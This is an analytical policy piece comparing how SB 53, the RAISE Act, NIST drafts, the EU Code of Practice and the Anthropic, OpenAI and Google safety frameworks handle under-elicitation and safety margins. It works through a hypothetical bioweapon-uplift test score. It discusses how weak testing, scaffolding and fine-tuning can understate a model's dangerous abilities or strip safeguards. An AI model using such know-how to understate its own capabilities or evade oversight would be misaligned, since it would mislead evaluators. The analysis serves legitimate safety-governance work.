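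SB 53 has no elicitation standard and doesn't mention a safety margin. A developer could comply with the law even if its framework omitted both. But if the developer promised a 15-point margin in its framework, the state could fine it for breaking that promise.

NIST's guidance could gain weight from a clause requiring companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. A final version of AI 800-1 that firmly recommended a margin would be an obvious candidate, and a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why. While the document remains an old draft that only asks developers to "consider" a margin, the clause adds very little.

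New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 came much closer to dealing with under-elicitation than the final law does. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it (fine-tuning), running it with more computing power (test-time compute) or combining it with other software (scaffolding). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and removed the specific list of tests.

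| | Thresholds | Elicitation | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | None published | Early access for government testers, on unpublished terms | None published |
| SB 53 | Each developer describes its own | No standard | No requirement |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Each developer describes its own | No standard | No requirement |

### Should guidance on methods stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that elicitation changes too quickly for law. AI 800-1 alone has been a draft for more than two years. If Congress had written the best scaffolds of 2024 into a statute, companies might now be required to run obsolete tests. Guidance on methods, such as the advice to tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another, will still be sound after today's models are out of use.

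Industry also fairly objects to duties that nobody knows how to fulfil. In its comments on the first AI 800-1 draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. A precise margin of safety would fall into that category for many risks, since NIST says methods for estimating later gains are lacking. CAISI also relies on cooperation. It drew on its work with leading developers when it wrote AI 800-2, and companies may be more open about failed tests with an agency that can't fine them.

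The argument against voluntary guidance is that the companies that most need it can ignore it. By December 2025, the first draft of AI 800-1 had been public for 17 months and the second for 11. Yet in METR's comparison that month, five companies made no commitment on elicitation, and three of them (xAI, NVIDIA and Magic) were American. Voluntary guidance also does nothing to reduce the competitive pressure to test less.

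Elicitation methods should stay flexible, because neither NIST nor a legislature can know which scaffold will work best next year. But a law could require each developer to disclose how hard it tried to elicit a model's abilities, how much it expects others to improve on its result, over what period, and how far that result is from the threshold. The developer would still choose the methods and the numbers. SB 53 already requires a published framework and a summary for each new model, so the extra work would be small for any company that has done the analysis, and probably burdensome only for those that haven't.

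## One test result under each set of rules

Suppose a developer tests how well a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The model scores 55%, and the developer treats 70% as dangerous. The developer expects better scaffolding to raise the score to 67% within six months, and considers anything from 60% to 74% plausible. The model has only ordinary safeguards and will run on the developer's own servers.

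Whether the model satisfies *M* + *G* + *U* < *T* depends on whether the developer counts the top of its forecast range. With the central forecast alone, the total is 55 + 12 = 67, and the model passes by 3 points. If the developer also allows for the top of the range, *U* is 7, the total is 74, and the model fails by 4 points. If the range covers 90% of possible outcomes and they follow a bell curve, the model has about a 24% chance of reaching 70% within six months.

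If the score rises steadily, it reaches 70% in seven and a half months under the central forecast, but in less than five months at the top of the range.

### Does the developer have to add safeguards?

Anthropic has withdrawn the strictest of the companies' rules, which appeared in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under that rule, the developer would have to treat the model as over the threshold unless the developer showed that a crossing was unlikely without surprising advances. The policy doesn't define "unlikely", so a developer could argue that a 24% chance qualifies. The argument is weak, because a developer that put a score of 74% inside its own plausible range could hardly be surprised by it.

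The model would therefore probably need the ASL-3 safeguards. If they weren't ready, the developer could temporarily block some of the model's responses, or switch to a less capable model for dangerous subjects. If no interim measure was good enough, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same result requires no new safeguards. The developer plans protections for models that have the dangerous ability, but has no rule for a model that may soon have it. In its next Risk Report, the developer must discuss whether it believes the threshold has been crossed, and it could say that it hasn't been.

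Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the outcome depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative threshold. At 70%, the model is below the threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. OpenAI starts work on safeguards early when a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, but a 24% chance doesn't meet that standard. At 50%, the same score would be a warning, and the group would have to weigh the rest of the evidence.

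OpenAI comes closer to a rule for handling uncertainty in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. There it promises "appropriate safety margins" and says, as an example, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. The example describes past decisions and doesn't commit OpenAI to repeating them. It also concerns a model's present ability, and a developer might be able to rule out a crossing today but still face one in five months.

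Google would respond to this score only if its alert threshold, which it doesn't publish, were 55% or lower. Leaving room for six months of gains at the central rate would put the threshold at 58%, and the model wouldn't trigger an alert. Leaving room for gains at the top of the range would put it at 51%, and the model would trigger one. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that after an alert it would draw up a response plan based on the test results and on how it meant to release the model. The model could get some protection earlier if it had reached Google's Tracked Capability Level for weapons.

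Under the EU Code, the 15 points between the score and the danger level cover the expected gain of 12, leaving 3 points for weak elicitation and a wrong forecast. The developer's own range implies that 7 points are needed, so the developer would struggle to defend 3 as "appropriate".

The developer could still release the model if it showed that its existing safeguards would keep the risk acceptable even at 74%. That would be difficult with only ordinary safeguards against biological misuse. The Code also leaves open whether a crossing five to eight months away counts as "foreseeably soon". If it does, the developer would have to act before going ahead.

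The NIST drafts require nothing, but a developer that followed the second draft closely would add the expected 12 points to its assessment and consider leaving a margin.

### Who decides, and what outsiders learn

The developer makes the first decision in every case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide under both versions. Under version 2.2, before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Under version 3.4, they share both after approving the Risk Report. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

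OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google also makes the decision internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

All three companies publish some test results, so outsiders might learn that the model scored 55%, but they would be less likely to learn about the forecast. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish a summary of its assessment and tell a US government agency if a model needed more than the basic safeguards. Under version 3.4, it must publish its evidence and reasoning, mark any redactions, and give at least 200 employees the full report. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each kind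 of risk and its reasons for release, though it may summarise or redact them. None of these rules specifically requires the company to publish the range of 60% to 74%.

Only the Code requires the developer to disclose the margin itself, and only to the AI Office. If the Model Report also gave the forecast, the Office could ask why the margin didn't cover the developer's own upper estimate. Under the NIST drafts, the developer would only keep records.

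### When the developer has to look again

If the developer repeats the test after three months, the model's predicted score is about 61% in the central forecast and 64% or 65% at the top of the range. Either way, the developer sees the rise before the model reaches 70%. If the developer waits six months, the model may have been above 70% for more than a month.

Under version 2.2, six months of improvements in elicitation triggered a new full assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about another month. At the top of the range, the developer might therefore confirm the crossing more than two months late. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order an earlier test but didn't have to.

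Version 3.4 has a shorter cycle, so the next Risk Report may appear after three months. But the check is weaker, because the report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication and doesn't have to include a new test with a better scaffold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no date. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe under the Code. The exception for a coming release makes sense if customers will soon switch to the new model, but less so if the old model stays available and is the one approaching 70%.

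Google might not test again, because the model hasn't changed. Under the Code, a developer that learned of a 64% score after three months would have grounds to update its report, because the rise would match the top of its range.

### If the developer publishes the weights

The six-month forecast is now too short. At the central rate of 2 points a month, the model reaches 79% after a year. Outsiders can also fine-tune it. If that adds 8 points straight away, the model starts at 63% and reaches 70% after only three and a half months of scaffolding gains.

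Under version 2.2, if the developer had to treat the model as over the threshold, it would have to show that attackers couldn't reliably get around the safeguards. Anthropic notes that this may be difficult or impossible once the weights are public, because fine-tuning can easily remove protections. The developer could therefore publish the weights only if it first showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. Version 3.4 has no separate rule for an open release.

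OpenAI counts releasing a model's weights as a significant change in deployment, which can require a new assessment even if OpenAI has already tested the model. Its testers would fine-tune the model as attackers might and find the extra 8 points. But 63% is still below the threshold, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't set how far below it a model must score before OpenAI releases the weights.

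Google's alert thresholds offer little protection in this case. They give the company time to act before a model becomes dangerous, but it can no longer add safeguards to copies that other people hold. Under the Code, a margin that covers only six months of gains would be hard to call appropriate when the weights may circulate for years. The signatory would have to forecast over a longer period or explain why attackers would have moved to another model by then. NIST's suggestion to offer the model online first would help more than a better forecast, because the developer could watch the score rise while it still controlled the weights.

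### If the testers used a weak agent

Suppose a better agent is already on the market and would raise the score from 55% to 65% today. The effect on the forecast depends on what the developer meant by "better scaffolding". If the developer was mostly predicting that people would use agents like this one, the six-month forecast stays at about 67%, but the model is already at 65%. If the developer was predicting only new techniques, the central forecast rises to 77%. A developer that doesn't know about the better agent can't tell which case it is in.

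Under version 2.2, the developer would not have shown that it tried as hard as a realistic attacker, so it would have to treat the model as over the threshold whatever the score. This assumes someone at the company notices the weak agent. Under version 3.4, the developer promises "significant effort" to investigate the risk. A reader of the Risk Report could criticise the test but couldn't point to a specific standard the test failed to meet.

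OpenAI promises to use the best scaffolds available, so testing with the weak agent would fall short of OpenAI's own framework. The Safety Advisory Group could ask for deeper research, but no particular consequence follows automatically. At Google, an alert threshold of 58% would now matter, because the model would have reached it with the better agent.

Under the Code, the weak test would probably be a breach, however wide the developer's margin, if the developer knew that customers used the better agent. Under the NIST drafts, the developer should allow for the gap between its own effort and an attacker's, which would be 10 points here, but there is no penalty for leaving it out.

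### If the developer already treats the model as over the threshold

In this case the safeguards for the threshold are already in place, so the developer would have to do the same things whether the true score was 55%, 67% or 74%. It therefore doesn't need a margin below 70%. Similarly, OpenAI applies its framework to a new deployment only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't cover.

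The margin now matters at the next threshold, such as the ability to help experts develop a new weapon. Suppose the developer has a harder test for this, with the danger level at 50%, and the model scores 30%. If scaffolding adds 12 points, the model reaches 42%. If it adds 19, the top of the range, the model reaches 49%, one point below the danger level. With 100 tasks in the test, sampling error alone is about 9 points in either direction, so the developer still can't be confident that the model will stay below the threshold.

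Version 2.2 dealt with this by requiring a follow-up assessment, in which the developer had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the next threshold, using the same elicitation and forecasts as before. Version 3.4 has a second weapons threshold but no such test. OpenAI's next level in biology is Critical, where a mistake is more serious because the developer needs safeguards during development as well as after release. The Code always has a next tier from which to measure a margin.

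The first threshold still matters because its safeguards may fail. If an attacker gets past the filters, a model at 74% gives more dangerous help than one at 55%. So the developer needs a margin for error in its safeguards, which the Code requires it to consider.

### Where a company's own framework and the Code differ

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform early AI policy, and governments have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks. Company frameworks and government rules therefore overlap a good deal. Where they differ, a developer can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one, because no company's framework forbids extra caution. A developer's own framework doesn't excuse it from the Code or the EU AI Act.

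In the original example, a developer using version 3.4 could release the model at 55% without stating a margin. As a signatory to the Code, it would have to apply one and report it to the AI Office.

OpenAI's two frameworks allow a closer comparison. The Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the safety framework it must have under the Code, and it also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The differences that matter most for under-elicitation are these:

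- **Risks covered.** For harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and the Preparedness Framework leaves out, the Frontier Governance Framework calls OpenAI's approach exploratory and lists no tiers. Without a tier, there is nothing to measure a margin from.
- **The highest tier.** OpenAI's top tier for hacking in the Frontier Governance Framework is nearly word for word the Critical threshold that Astra met in September, and the version published in May has no tier above it. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain the unreached tier that the Code requires.
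- **Outsiders' scaffolds.** OpenAI's examples of changes that would lead to an updated report are further post-training, new uses or integrations in its own systems, and serious incidents. The Code's examples also include changes in how other people build the model into their systems. OpenAI's list isn't exhaustive, but a customer's agent that raises the score to 67% fits the Code's examples better.
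- **Competitors.** Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first find that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the other developer. Measure 4.1 of the Code has no equivalent, so a competitor's model at 75% wouldn't remove the need for a margin.
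- **Responsibility.** OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework. For the Code, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. Neither document explains what happens if the two disagree about whether 3 points is enough.

The consequences of a breach also differ. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the Code, and the AI Office can also take action. If OpenAI breaks the Preparedness Framework, employees can raise the matter and the company will investigate. SB 53's fines apply to the Frontier Governance Framework, so the promise of "appropriate safety margins" in that framework carries more legal weight than the Preparedness Framework's statement that a score is a lower bound.

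The table compares the rules as written. SB 53 penalties may also apply where a company has included a rule in its California framework.

| | Form of the margin | Later gains | Elicitation standard | Duty to disclose | If the developer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | "Sufficiently" far below, no number | Counted unless "surprising" | What a realistic attacker could manage | Public summary of the assessment | Internal investigation and correction |
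| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None stated | No general forecast | "Significant effort" | Risk Report, with redactions | Internal investigation, and possibly public notice |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None stated, but a score is a lower bound | Left to judgement | Best available scaffolds and very few refusals | Results and reasons, with redactions | Internal investigation and correction |
| Google, version 3.1 | Alert threshold at an unpublished distance | Covered by a buffer of no stated size | "Appropriate" scaffolding and test-time compute | No duty to publish the margin | No outside penalty under the framework itself |
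| EU Code | "Appropriate", no number | Developer must take them into account | At least state of the art | Margin and its conditions, to the AI Office | Orders, recall or fines under the AI Act |
| NIST drafts | Developer should "consider" one | Developer should estimate them | "Maximize model performance" | None | None |
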